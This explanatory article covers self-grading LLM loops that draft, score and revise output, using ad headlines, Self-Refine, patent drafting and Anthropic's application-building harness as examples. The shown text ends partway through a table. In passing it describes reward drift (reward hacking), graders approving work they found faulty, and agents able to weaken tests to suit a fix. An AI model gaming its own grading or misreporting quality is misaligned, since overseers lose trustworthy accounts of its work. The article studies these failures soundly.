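# Self-grading AI agents that revise their own output: how evaluate-and-revise loops work and where they fail

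## What an evaluate-and-revise loop is and what it can check

An evaluate-and-revise loop drafts an item, grades it against written criteria, and rewrites it until it passes or the loop reaches a limit. In most loops, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the item, and very often an LLM grades it too. Companies use these loops for advertising copy, research briefs, spreadsheets and software, largely to save money. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic grading of Amazon's search ads cost 1/200 as much as human review and took 1/42 of the time.

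The writer is the model call that produces or rewrites the item. The grader is the rule, model call or person that scores it. The grader uses a rubric, which contains the written criteria and the scale, and a pass threshold, which is the lowest score an item can get without being sent back for rewriting. The loop is self-grading if the same underlying model writes and grades.

### One batch of 100 headlines

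Suppose a shop sells an insulated steel bottle and wants 100 headlines for search ads that link to the bottle's product page. According to that page, the bottle holds 750 ml, keeps drinks cold for 24 hours and costs $32, with shipping extra. The ads will run on Google, and Google's *About responsive search ads* limits each ad to 15 headlines and each headline to 30 characters.

The loop begins when the writer drafts 100 headlines from the product page and a short brief. One of them is "Ice-Cold Drinks for 24 Hours", which just fits at 28 characters.

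The grader then scores each headline on every criterion in the rubric and gives a reason for each score. The rubric's wording matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the manual page for its ready-made loop, recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026), a worked guide to the same product, warns that a grader's default failure is to approve everything. A grader asked whether a headline is accurate can skim the text and agree, but if it has to find the sentence on the product page that supports each claim, a person can check what it found.

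The third step compares the scores with the threshold. In the Amazon system, a model scored each headline from 0 to 5 for relevance to the search term, and the system replaced anything under 4. About 75% of the unfiltered ads scored 4 or 5, so at that rate about 25 of the 100 bottle headlines would need revision after the first round. A rubric with several criteria also needs a rule for combining the scores. Averaging is a poor rule because a pleasant tone can make up for a false price. An Anthropic engineer who built a loop for writing web applications gave each criterion its own hard threshold, and work that missed any of them failed.

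Next, the writer gets feedback on the failures only. *KLEAR* (2026), a system that rewrites Korean test questions for language models, returns every criterion that a question failed, with the reasons and an instruction to fix those failures without damaging the rest. That instruction matters because fixing one fault can introduce another. Shortening "Keeps Your Drinks Ice-Cold for 24 Hours", which is nine characters too long, to "Ice-Cold Drinks, Always" fixes the length but makes the claim false. A rewritten headline therefore has to go through the entire rubric again, as a revised question does in *KLEAR*. Headlines that passed are left unchanged, since rewriting them could introduce a fault.

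The loop stops when everything has passed or when it has used up its attempts. *KLEAR* allows one revision. Anthropic's product allows three iterations by default and 20 at most, and it records how the run ended: "satisfied" if the item met the rubric, "max_iterations_reached" if the attempts ran out, and "failed" if the rubric did not fit the item at all. Only "satisfied" is a pass, but a script that doesn't check this status could publish the output in all three cases.

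In pseudocode, with every score on a scale of 0 to 5 and a simple rule returning either 0 or 5:

```
THRESHOLD    = 4
MAX_REWRITES = 3

headlines = writer.draft(product_page, brief, count = 100)

for text in headlines:
    best = none
    for attempt in 0 .. MAX_REWRITES:
        scores, reasons = grader.grade(text, rubric, product_page)
        failed = criteria with score < THRESHOLD

        if best is none or count(failed) < best.failures:
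            best = (text, failures = count(failed))

        if failed is empty:
            release(text)
            break
        if attempt == MAX_REWRITES:
            hold_for_a_person(best)
            break

        text = writer.rewrite(text, reasons for failed, product_page)
```

A cap on retries and a record of the best version are easy to leave out. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short code sample of the same pattern, has neither. It runs until the grader returns PASS, then outputs the latest text.

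The cap saves money and also limits the chance that a bad headline passes because of a grading error. If the grader wrongly passes a bad headline one time in twenty, its mistakes are independent across rounds, and the rewrites do not help, the headline has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of passing within four gradings, and would eventually pass if there were no cap.

The last version is not necessarily the best. The engineer behind the web-application loop regularly preferred a middle iteration to the final one, even though scores generally rose. The record in the pseudocode only partly solves this problem, because it ranks versions by the grader's verdicts. If the shop's editor disagrees with the grader about which headline is best, the editor can be sure of finding the one they prefer only if the loop has kept every version.

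Nowicki and Bhat printed the trace of a complete run, in which the writer produced a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The first draft met five of seven coverage criteria. It gave no figure for the fees that utilities charge on peak demand, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news article where the rubric required the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The writer supplied the figure and went to the regulator's website, but returned with a press release that the company had filed there. The grader sent the brief back again. The press release would have passed if the rubric had required only a document from the regulator's site. The grader passed the third version, about 13 minutes after the start. This is a single demonstration by the vendor, so it shows how the parts work together but not how often they do.

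### What "self" can mean

In the closest form of self-grading, the model writes the headline and scores it in the same response, with all its reasoning about the headline still in its context (the text it can see when it answers). Adding the rubric to the writer's instructions may improve the draft, but the writer is still grading its own work. Nowicki and Bhat point out that such a writer will report a pass whenever it judges that its draft passes, and will not reopen a page it has cited to check the wording of a quotation.

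The same model can also grade in a fresh context. In Anthropic's product, the grader uses the same model and tools as the writer but starts with only the rubric and the finished item. Anthropic calls this a separate grader, but it still counts as self-grading here because only the context is separate. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, takes a halfway approach in *Deep Agents*, which hands the grading to a dedicated sub-agent that can read the full transcript, including the writer's account of its own work.

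A different model may do the grading instead. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, report that major agent platforms now offer a separate small model that judges after every turn whether the agent has met its goal. The grader may also be a person. At Amazon, reviewers accepted or rejected 150,000 generated ads by hand. Neither arrangement is strictly self-grading, although the grading model can have much in common with the agent's model.

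### Four kinds of criterion

The criterion determines which of these graders is good enough. The criteria for the bottle headlines fall into four kinds, which differ in what could settle a dispute about a score.

| Kind of criterion | A headline that falls short | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Keeps Your Drinks Ice-Cold for 24 Hours" | Counting characters |
| Factual match | "Free Shipping on Every Bottle" | The product page |
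| Brand tone | "OMG! Hydration Goals, Babe!" | The judgement of people who know the brand |
| Likelihood of a click | "Steel Bottle, 750 ml" (perhaps) | What the audience does |

Checking length doesn't require a model. A rule can count the characters and give the same answer every time, whoever wrote the text. But it has to be the right rule. Google counts each Korean, Japanese or Chinese character as two, and warns that a headline full of wide letters such as "m" may be too wide for some browser sizes. Excess length can also be hard to fix, even though it is easy to detect. Most of the headlines that Liu and colleagues first generated broke the 30-character limit whatever prompt they tried, and retrying could take up to ten attempts. They had more success when they had the writer produce twice as many headlines as they needed and used a second call to condense them. A rule can also check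 for banned words. The Amazon system rejects any ad that contains "sale", "discounts" or "clearance". This check is quick and consistent, but it would presumably miss "half the usual price".

The grader needs the source to check whether a text matches the facts. In *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search ads, the grader checks each ad against the landing page. It gives one Pass or Fail for the statements about what the product does and another for the brand named, and it lists the evidence found or missing for both. A grader that sees only the headline cannot do this. It can judge that 24 hours is plausible for a steel bottle, but 48 hours is also plausible, so it cannot tell which is correct. The Amazon team had a similar problem when the search term "Stanley Cup" produced ads about ice hockey, while shoppers meant a fashionable drinking cup. When the team gave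 the grader the product data, the grader wrongly rejected about half as many good ads as before. No such check can detect an error on the product page itself.

Brand tone can't be checked by counting or by comparison with a source, but vendors offer to grade it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists copy that has to match a brand voice among the suitable uses. It describes Spiral, a writing agent from the company Every, which scores drafts against Every's editorial principles and the user's own voice and returns only those that score high enough. The announcement gives no figures on whether Every's editors would agree with the scores. Splitting the judgement into narrower questions can make it easier. The engineer with the web-application loop found "is this design beautiful?" hard to answer consistently, so he asked whether a design followed a set of written principles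 and supplied graded examples. For the bottle, "sounds like us" might become "no exclamation marks, no slang, no superlatives", which turns part of the criterion into rules. The rest still requires judgement, which can be imprecise. When Liu and colleagues used a model to grade relevance, also a matter of judgement, its scores were imprecise between 2 and 4, the range where the threshold had to go.

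Before people have seen an ad, an agent can only predict whether they will click on it. A headline can be short, true and in the right voice, and still attract nobody. *Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation* (2025) divides ad quality into length, consistency with the product and performance, leaving out tone. It forecasts performance with a simulation built on past click-through rates, the share of viewers who click. An outcome measure, by contrast, is a record of what real people did, such as clicks or sign-ups, which the agent cannot write to.

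Liu and colleagues compared their ads with template ads in a randomised test over 10,000 search terms. Their ads drew 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on desktop computers. The click-through rate hardly changed, and the difference could be due to chance. (In the paper's abstract, the 9% is the increase in click-through rate, but in the detailed results it is the increase in clicks.) The additional clicks came mainly from the search engine showing the ads more often, which nobody could have determined from the text of a headline. Google also shows headlines in changing combinations, so a click is evidence about the whole ad and only indirectly about any one line in it.

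*KLEAR* ran into the same limit with its test questions, which could satisfy all eleven criteria of the rubric and still be far too easy, because no criterion measured difficulty. *KLEAR* therefore had a weaker model attempt each question and sent back those it answered correctly. The equivalent test for a headline is to run the ad.

### How verdicts go wrong

A false pass occurs when the grader passes a bad item, and a false rejection occurs when it fails a good one. Liu and colleagues call the two rates "concerned" and "wasted", names that reflect their different consequences. A false pass shows "Free Shipping" to customers who will have to pay for it, while a false rejection usually leads to one more rewrite. The two rates also trade off against each other. When the Amazon team raised its relevance threshold, false passes fell somewhat and false rejections rose steeply.

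Counting either requires reference labels, which are verdicts from careful human review used to check the grader. A held-out set is a portion of those labelled items that no person or program tuning the writer or the grader can access. Reference labels can also be wrong. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of their reviewers' rejections, they found that 29% were mistakes.

Circular evaluation is grading that depends on the same model, context or assumptions that produced the output, so agreement between writer and grader is weak evidence of quality. Park and Choi describe one form, the "in-band" grader, which reads only what the agent has put into the session. If the agent writes that sales improved, this grader can assess the sentence but can't check whether sales actually improved.

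Reward drift means the score rises over the rounds while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

Criteria drift is a change over time in the standard the grader applies, whether deliberate or unnoticed. Some drift is hard to avoid, because people need criteria to grade but tend to discover their criteria while grading.

Reports on graders often give a single figure, the percentage of items on which grader and reviewer agree. When most items are good, this figure flatters the grader. Take a reviewer who accepts 97 of the 100 headlines. A program that passed all 100 unread would agree with that reviewer 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

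kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of items. By chance, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.16 for the Amazon figures, where the reported agreement was 89.57%, and 0 for the program that passed everything without reading it.

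### Who may pass an item

There are three views on who should decide whether an item is released. The first is that a model with clear criteria can find and repair the faults in its own text, so its own approval is enough. This view requires that feedback demonstrably improves the output and that the model can supply such feedback, the two conditions Anthropic attached to its code sample. The second is that the writer should never grade its own work, because agents tend to praise their own mediocre work and, in the experience of the Anthropic engineer, it is far easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make a writer self-critical. Park and Choi defend the third view, that when success depends on the world outside the loop, as it does with clicks, a better grader inside the loop is not enough and an item should pass only on evidence from outside.

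## The view that a model can improve its own text by criticising it

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Self-Refine* that a language model's first output is often not the best it can produce, and that the same model can improve it by criticising it, without extra training or a second model. They base this on how people write, giving the example of someone who types "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, notices that it sounds rude and writes a politer request. That person already knew how to be polite, but only saw the problem on reading the first version.

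One good reason to expect self-criticism to work is that judging can be easier than writing. To write a headline for the steel bottle, the model has to make a true claim, match the shop's tone and stay within 30 characters, all at the same time. Once the headline is written, the model can check those requirements one by one with the whole text in front of it. It may well detect that "Free Shipping on Every Bottle" contradicts the product page, even though it just wrote that line.

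Specific feedback, such as "shipping costs extra, so remove 'free'", also rules out most possible revisions, unlike "make it better", which leaves almost all of them open. Many faults are slips that the model can easily fix once the feedback identifies them. A second pass takes a couple of model calls, which cost far less than an editor's time.

### What Self-Refine tested

Self-Refine gives the same model three prompts, one each for the draft, the feedback and the revision. Each prompt contains worked examples, and the feedback examples all name a particular phrase and suggest a particular change. In symbols:

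```
draft:      y₀   = M(p_gen ‖ x)
feedback:   fbₜ  = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
revision:   yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)
```

M is the model, x is the task, each p is a prompt, y is a draft, fb is feedback, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The feedback call receives only the task and the latest draft. The revision call receives every draft and comment so far, which is meant to stop the model from repeating mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds.

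In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises its reply for containing no information about table tennis. It revises the reply to mention quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and to ask whether the user has played before.

Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of them:

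| Task | Measure | Without revision | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Invent an acronym for a title | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given keywords | Keyword coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Make code more readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
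| Make code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solve mathematics problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Some of these measures are more reliable than others. A program can count keywords or check the answer to a sum. For the first three tasks, Madaan and colleagues compared 150 pairs of outputs per task themselves, without knowing which method produced which output. They preferred the revised output in 75% of the sentiment pairs and the original in 21%. The figures were 48% and 20% for conversation, and 45% and 12% for acronyms. The remaining pairs were ties. They also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges and found that it matched human preferences 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-4 also assessed the variable names.

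The two conversation scores add up to 100 for all three models, so they are evidently the shares of comparisons won by the first and revised replies. GPT-4's revised replies beat its first replies about three times in four, which shows a clear preference but not how good either reply was.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether revision improves output only because it gives the model more attempts. They had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and human judges preferred the revised output to all four.

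In mathematics, the gain was only 0.2 points for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. A wrong step is harder to spot than a missing keyword because the reasoning around it can still read well. When Madaan and colleagues restricted revision to answers known to be wrong, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, so failure to find the errors was at least part of the problem. Later studies of unaided self-correction often found the same.

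A loop that improves most drafts may still be unfit to approve them for release. Revision tripled GPT-4's keyword coverage, which is a strong result, but the coverage only reached 45%, still far from complete.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that retry a whole task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with that note in its context. The agent solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4, the best earlier result. The agent could also run its code against tests it had written, so it did not rely on rereading alone.

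### When the pattern fits

Anthropic recommends its December 2024 code sample, the "evaluator-optimizer", when the evaluation criteria are clear and repeated refinement is worth the effort. Anthropic's two signs of a good fit are that feedback demonstrably improves the output and that the model can provide such feedback itself.

Self-Refine found that feedback helped a model revise its output, but the benefit of making that feedback specific varied by task. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback and 0 with none. Specific feedback beat vague feedback by only 2.4 points on writing acronyms and 1.5 on making code faster. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions in mathematics and code, and traced most of them to the model's own feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed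 an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

A shop could test for both signs before building anything. Its editor could comment on 20 weak headlines and see whether the model's rewrites are better than the originals. If they aren't, there is little point in automating the comments. If they are, the model could then write the comments itself, and the editor could judge whether the new rewrites are as good as the first ones.

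In Anthropic's own example, a small programming task, the writer had to build a stack (a list that a program adds to and removes from at one end) that could also return its smallest value instantly. The grader accepted that the first version worked but sent it back because it returned nothing when the stack was empty, instead of raising an error, and because it lacked documentation. The second version fixed both problems. The writer clearly had the ability to avoid them the first time, and a second pass is good for fixing slips of this kind. The grader had also been instructed to pass the code only if it had no further suggestions.

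### How people use it

Content teams use this pattern with rubrics and thresholds. Tania Brown, a growth marketing manager, describes her version in Search Engine Land's *7 feedback loops for self-improving AI content workflows*. Her rubric for LinkedIn posts has ten criteria, including a single clear insight and the absence of platitudes. She recommends scoring each criterion on a scale such as 1 to 10. The grader must give a specific diagnosis of anything that scores below the threshold, and the writer uses that diagnosis to revise.

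Brown caps the loop at two rounds and then passes the draft to a person. She reasons that more rewriting won't help a draft that still scores six for specificity after two rewrites, because it needs material that the sources don't contain. She also gives the writer and the reviewer separate contexts. At first her reviewer checked both facts and style, but she found that it did neither well, so she moved fact-checking to another agent that reads the draft alongside every source it cites. Brown describes her practice but gives no measurements of quality with and without the loop, so her account isn't evidence that the loop works.

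Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter loop in more detail in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They studied 800 attempts at scientific research by AI agents and had another agent write an analysis of each attempt. A script then checked the analysis. Its requirements usually included at least 16,000 characters and 28 numbered issues, and at least 85% of the issues had to contain something checkable, such as a number or a file name.

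If an analysis failed, the program added the exact list of failed checks to the prompt for the next attempt. For example, the list might include an entry that the section on execution had seven issues and needed ten, with advice to find real additional problems rather than split one problem into three. The new version had to contain at least five more issues than the last one and keep every correct finding. If two regeneration attempts failed, the program stopped retrying that analysis for the time being. According to Fei and colleagues, most first failures occurred because the analysis narrowly missed a single length or count requirement, which a fresh attempt fixed, or because the agent ran out of time.

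This loop has an advantage over self-grading because a model's arguments can't change a script's score. But the script mostly checks form, so an analysis with 28 detailed but mistaken complaints could pass, and demanding five more issues could encourage the model to invent some. The finished analyses agreed fairly well with human experts on which failures had occurred, with a kappa of 0.75, against 0.53 for a single model call. But the analysing agent could also open the files and run the code, while the single call had only the transcript, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regeneration.

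### Tests with newer models

Researchers have since tried revision on longer documents and with much stronger models. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, draft patent applications from technical reports and then revise them. In one arm, the drafting agent received a report from a separately run model judge, which had scored the draft and recommended changes. In the other, it received only an instruction to revise and improve the draft. The judge scored five aspects of each draft from 1 to 10, and these are its average scores across nine inventions by the fourth round:

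| Reasoning setting | First draft | Told only to improve it | Given the judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

At the Instant setting, an agent told only to improve its draft made about 70% of the gain it made when guided by reports. At Extra-High, it made about half. This supports the view that a model can improve its own text, since the agent had no criticism but its own. However, its gains tended to level off, while the guided drafts kept improving through the fourth round. With reports, the cheaper Instant setting finished almost level with Extra-High without them.

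The same judge wrote the reports and gave the scores. A draft rewritten to answer a judge's complaints should get a higher score from that judge, whether or not it is a better patent.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) avoids this overlap by using a different model for the final scores. A judge model read an answer to a medical question together with the rubric, chose one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, and wrote feedback. The answering model then revised once. The independent grader's mean score rose in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. One judge model produced larger gains than the other in every matched comparison, so the quality of the critic mattered, as it did in Self-Refine. This is good evidence that feedback can improve an answer. But the feedback came from a dedicated judge with a rubric, so the result supports the first of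 Anthropic's two signs more than the second. The study also tested only one revision. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which tested question answering rather than writing, repeated self-revision brought little improvement after the first pass.

A grader might also give later drafts higher scores simply because they are revisions. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a writer and a reviewer that produce market research reports together, raises this concern about its own rising scores. To check, the researchers had a model compare versions of the same report from different rounds without being told which came first, and it consistently chose the later one. The researchers also read the reports briefly and agreed. The early reports had left out important findings and contained charts with overlapping text, faults that are easy to point out and fix.

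Two smaller results also support this view, but more weakly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers rescored rejected research papers that had been revised in response to their comments. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by models, and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 written by people. Some of that rise may not come from the revisions, because papers selected for low scores tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them. *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated prompting raised content scores by 3.84% to 11.02%, but for only six proposals. The accuracy of their references stopped improving after the third round.

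For advertising copy, the patent study is the most useful of these tests, because Koike-Akino and colleagues also had a patent attorney score drafts, in 22 matched cases. The judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, which matters when setting a pass threshold. The correlation between their scores (where 1 is perfect) also varied widely by criterion. It was 0.83 for the figures, 0.62 for how fully the draft disclosed the invention, and only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. These numbers are rough with only 22 cases, but they give some reason to think the attorney would like the figures better when the judge's score for them rises, and almost no reason to think so for the claims.

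## The view that the writer should not be its own grader

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) makes the fullest case for taking the pass decision away from the writer. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and controls which call runs next. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic Labs, built the web-application loop mentioned earlier. He found that agents tend to praise their own mediocre work, most strongly in design, because no test can settle whether a page looks polished or generic. He also saw poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

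Giving the grading to a second agent didn't by itself remove the leniency, because the second agent was also an LLM and tended to grade LLM output generously. It may also share the writer's errors, which is a separate problem. But it was much easier to make sceptical than the writer was. One likely reason is that the two jobs need conflicting instructions. A writer told to distrust everything it produces may hedge or never finish, whereas a grader can be as harsh as the developer likes because it doesn't have to produce the work.

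A fresh context may also help. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare two ways to review a coding agent's work. In the first, the developer asks the agent, in the same session, whether it missed anything. The agent's explanation of the change is still in its context, and agreeing with that explanation is the easiest way to continue. In the second, a new session receives only the changed lines. According to the slides, the new session is no smarter, but its context contains no earlier approval that could bias the review.

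### Grading taste

Rajasekaran started with web page design, where Claude without intervention produced safe layouts that were functional but dull. He wrote four criteria. Design quality meant that the colours, type, layout and images formed a coherent whole with its own mood. Originality meant visible, deliberate choices, so unmodified stock components failed, as did typical AI habits such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered basics such as spacing and contrast. Functionality covered whether people could find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

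He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. This makes sense for most rubrics, because a criterion that nearly every draft passes does little to distinguish good drafts from bad ones.

To calibrate the grader, he gave it example designs with detailed score breakdowns. The examples aligned its judgement with his preferences and reduced the drift in its scores from round to round. They also made the loop optimise for one person's taste, which is fine if that person is the client.

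The grader used Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, to open the live page, move around it and take screenshots. It then scored the page on each criterion and wrote a detailed critique for the writer. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds per design, and a full run could take four hours.

After each critique, the writer had to choose between refining its current design, if the scores were rising, and switching to a completely different style. Most loops don't offer this choice. The bottle-headline loop, for example, only repairs named faults, so each rewrite is likely to stay close to the first draft. Rajasekaran asked for a Dutch art museum's website, and the ninth version was a polished dark page, much as he had expected. In the tenth round, the writer scrapped it and built a 3D room with a chequered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.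 He had never seen such a leap from a single attempt.

The scores eventually levelled off with room for improvement. The designs also became more complicated as the writer answered criticism with more ambitious ideas, which may partly explain why he sometimes preferred a middle version to the last.

Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and the wording affected the style of the designs in ways he hadn't fully foreseen. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Similarly, a shop that writes in its rubric that headlines should "feel like an adventure" might get 100 similar headlines about mountains.

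Even the first drafts, which no grader had seen, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the writer what good work looks like, which doesn't require a second agent. A team could try adding a rubric to the writer's prompt first, since that takes almost no work.

### Agreeing what "done" means

Rajasekaran used three agents to build complete applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. He told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one of those would spread to everything built on it. The writer then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. It still checked its own work before handing it over, but that check no longer decided whether the work passed.

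The grader clicked through the running application as a user would and tested the server and the database. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with the hard threshold described earlier. When a sprint failed, the writer received detailed feedback on what had gone wrong.

Before each sprint, the writer and the grader negotiated a "sprint contract". The writer proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the grader reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed, and the writer started coding only after that. The contract turned the planner's deliberately general specification into testable criteria. There were 27 for the level editor in a game-making program.

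Agreeing on the standard in advance makes it harder to settle afterwards for whatever the writer produced. But both parties to this contract were models, and they could still agree on a test that was too easy. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends a stricter procedure for fixing bugs. The agent writes a test that fails because of the bug and, at the developer's request, confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The developer then saves the test and blocks the agent from editing it while it works on the fix. Passing the test is then better evidence that the fix works, because the agent can't weaken the test to suit the fix. For the bottle headlines, an editor would similarly approve the rubric before the first draft and prevent the writer from changing it.

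### What the harness cost and produced

To test the harness, Rajasekaran gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a retro video game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (for drawing characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and he mentions no other model for the grader, so the harness was still self-grading in the sense that one model both produced and graded the work.

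| Set-up | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 |

The harness cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long. The single agent's program looked right when he opened it, but in the game itself, characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls. The harness built a more polished program from a plan with 16 features, and he could play the game. However, his character overlapped a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump left him stuck.

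The grader's reports were specific enough for the writer to act on without further investigation, and they described bugs that a grader looking at screenshots could easily have missed. In one report, a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. In another, the delete key did nothing because a line of code required two selections and clicking made only one. In a third, the server rejected requests to reorder animation frames because it tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

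This is one developer's account of his own system, not a controlled trial. Unlike the single agent, the harness had not only a grader but also a planner, sprint contracts, Anthropic's written guidance on design and far more time. Rajasekaran judged the results himself and knew which set-up had produced each one. He reports only one run of each set-up, and such runs can vary a lot. In an informal benchmark published by Autonomic, the same loop with identical prompts used 55% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on its second run than on its first.

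Isolating the grader's contribution would require running the same planner and writer several times with and without the grader, on equal budgets, and having someone judge the programs without knowing which runs had used it. The individual bug reports are stronger evidence than the overall comparison because they describe faults in work the writer had already been told to check.

### Making a grader sceptical

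In Rajasekaran's experience, Claude is a poor tester without special preparation. In early runs, the grader found real faults but reasoned that they weren't a big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

To correct this, he read the grader's logs, found where its judgement differed from his, and changed its instructions to deal with those cases. He repeated this several times before he considered the grading reasonable. Even then, it missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

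Suppose the log for the bottle headlines shows that the grader identified a conflict between "Free Shipping on Every Bottle" and the product page, but passed the headline because such offers are common in advertising. Telling the grader to "be strict" might make it reject good headlines too. A better correction would be "Any conflict with the product page is a fail, even if the claim is common in advertising", because it rules out the grader's reason for passing the headline.

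This kind of tuning takes a person's time, and the result is only as good as that person's judgement. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the tuned grader agreed with him, or with anyone else, so "reasonable" is his impression.

### When a separate grader stops being worth it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while he was trying to simplify the harness. He first cut it radically, but the result did not match the original's performance and he could not tell which parts mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. He removed the sprints first, because the new model could work coherently for longer without them. The grader now examined the whole program after a build.

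His projects had been at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could write well alone, and the grader caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably by itself, and he found the grader an unnecessary expense on those. The grader still helped with the parts that were difficult for the new model.

A better writer makes the same grader less useful. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad headlines and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 20 headlines in 100 are bad, it sends back 16 bad headlines and 4 good ones. If a better writer produces only one bad headline in 100, the grader sends back about five good headlines and usually the bad one, so most of the rewriting is wasted.

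Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking for a music production program that runs in a web browser. This is how the time and money were divided:

| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First grading | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second grading | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
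| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third grading | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

An estimate of what a separate grader costs should include the rewrites it prompts. The three gradings cost $10.39, or about 8% of the total, but the two rebuilds that followed the first two gradings cost another $42.77, which brings the grader's share to about 43%.

In this case, the money paid for useful feedback. In the first round, the grader praised the program's appearance but failed it because users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline and had no controls for the instruments, although the specification required both features. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The grader was less useful on musical taste, because Claude can't hear.

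Rajasekaran concludes that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions can quickly go out of date. Anthropic had a similar experience with the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company removed over 80% of them for its newest models without a measurable loss on its coding tests, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

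Anthropic's advice on separate graders now differs between models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends checking long tasks with separate agents that start from a fresh context, because these "tend to outperform self-critique". *Prompting Claude Opus 5* includes a sample instruction not to use other agents to double-check work. The instruction is meant to limit delegation, because Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models and delegating small tasks multiplies their cost and time. The two recommendations are consistent if long, difficult work needs a second agent and short, routine work doesn't, which is roughly the distinction Rajasekaran made. But neither guide gives figures that would help a developer decide whether a particular task needs one.

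### What agent products show their graders

Anthropic's *Best practices* explains that without a check it can run, Claude stops when the work looks done. Agent products now offer several ways to grade the work instead of relying on that impression. These methods differ in who grades and what the grader can see.

| Feature | Who grades | What the grader sees | Can it run checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
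| Outcomes, in Claude Managed Agents | The same model in a separate context | The rubric and the finished item | Yes |
| `/goal`, in Claude Code | A small, fast model | The condition and the conversation | No |
| Goals, in OpenAI's Codex | The agent doing the work | Everything in its own session | Yes |

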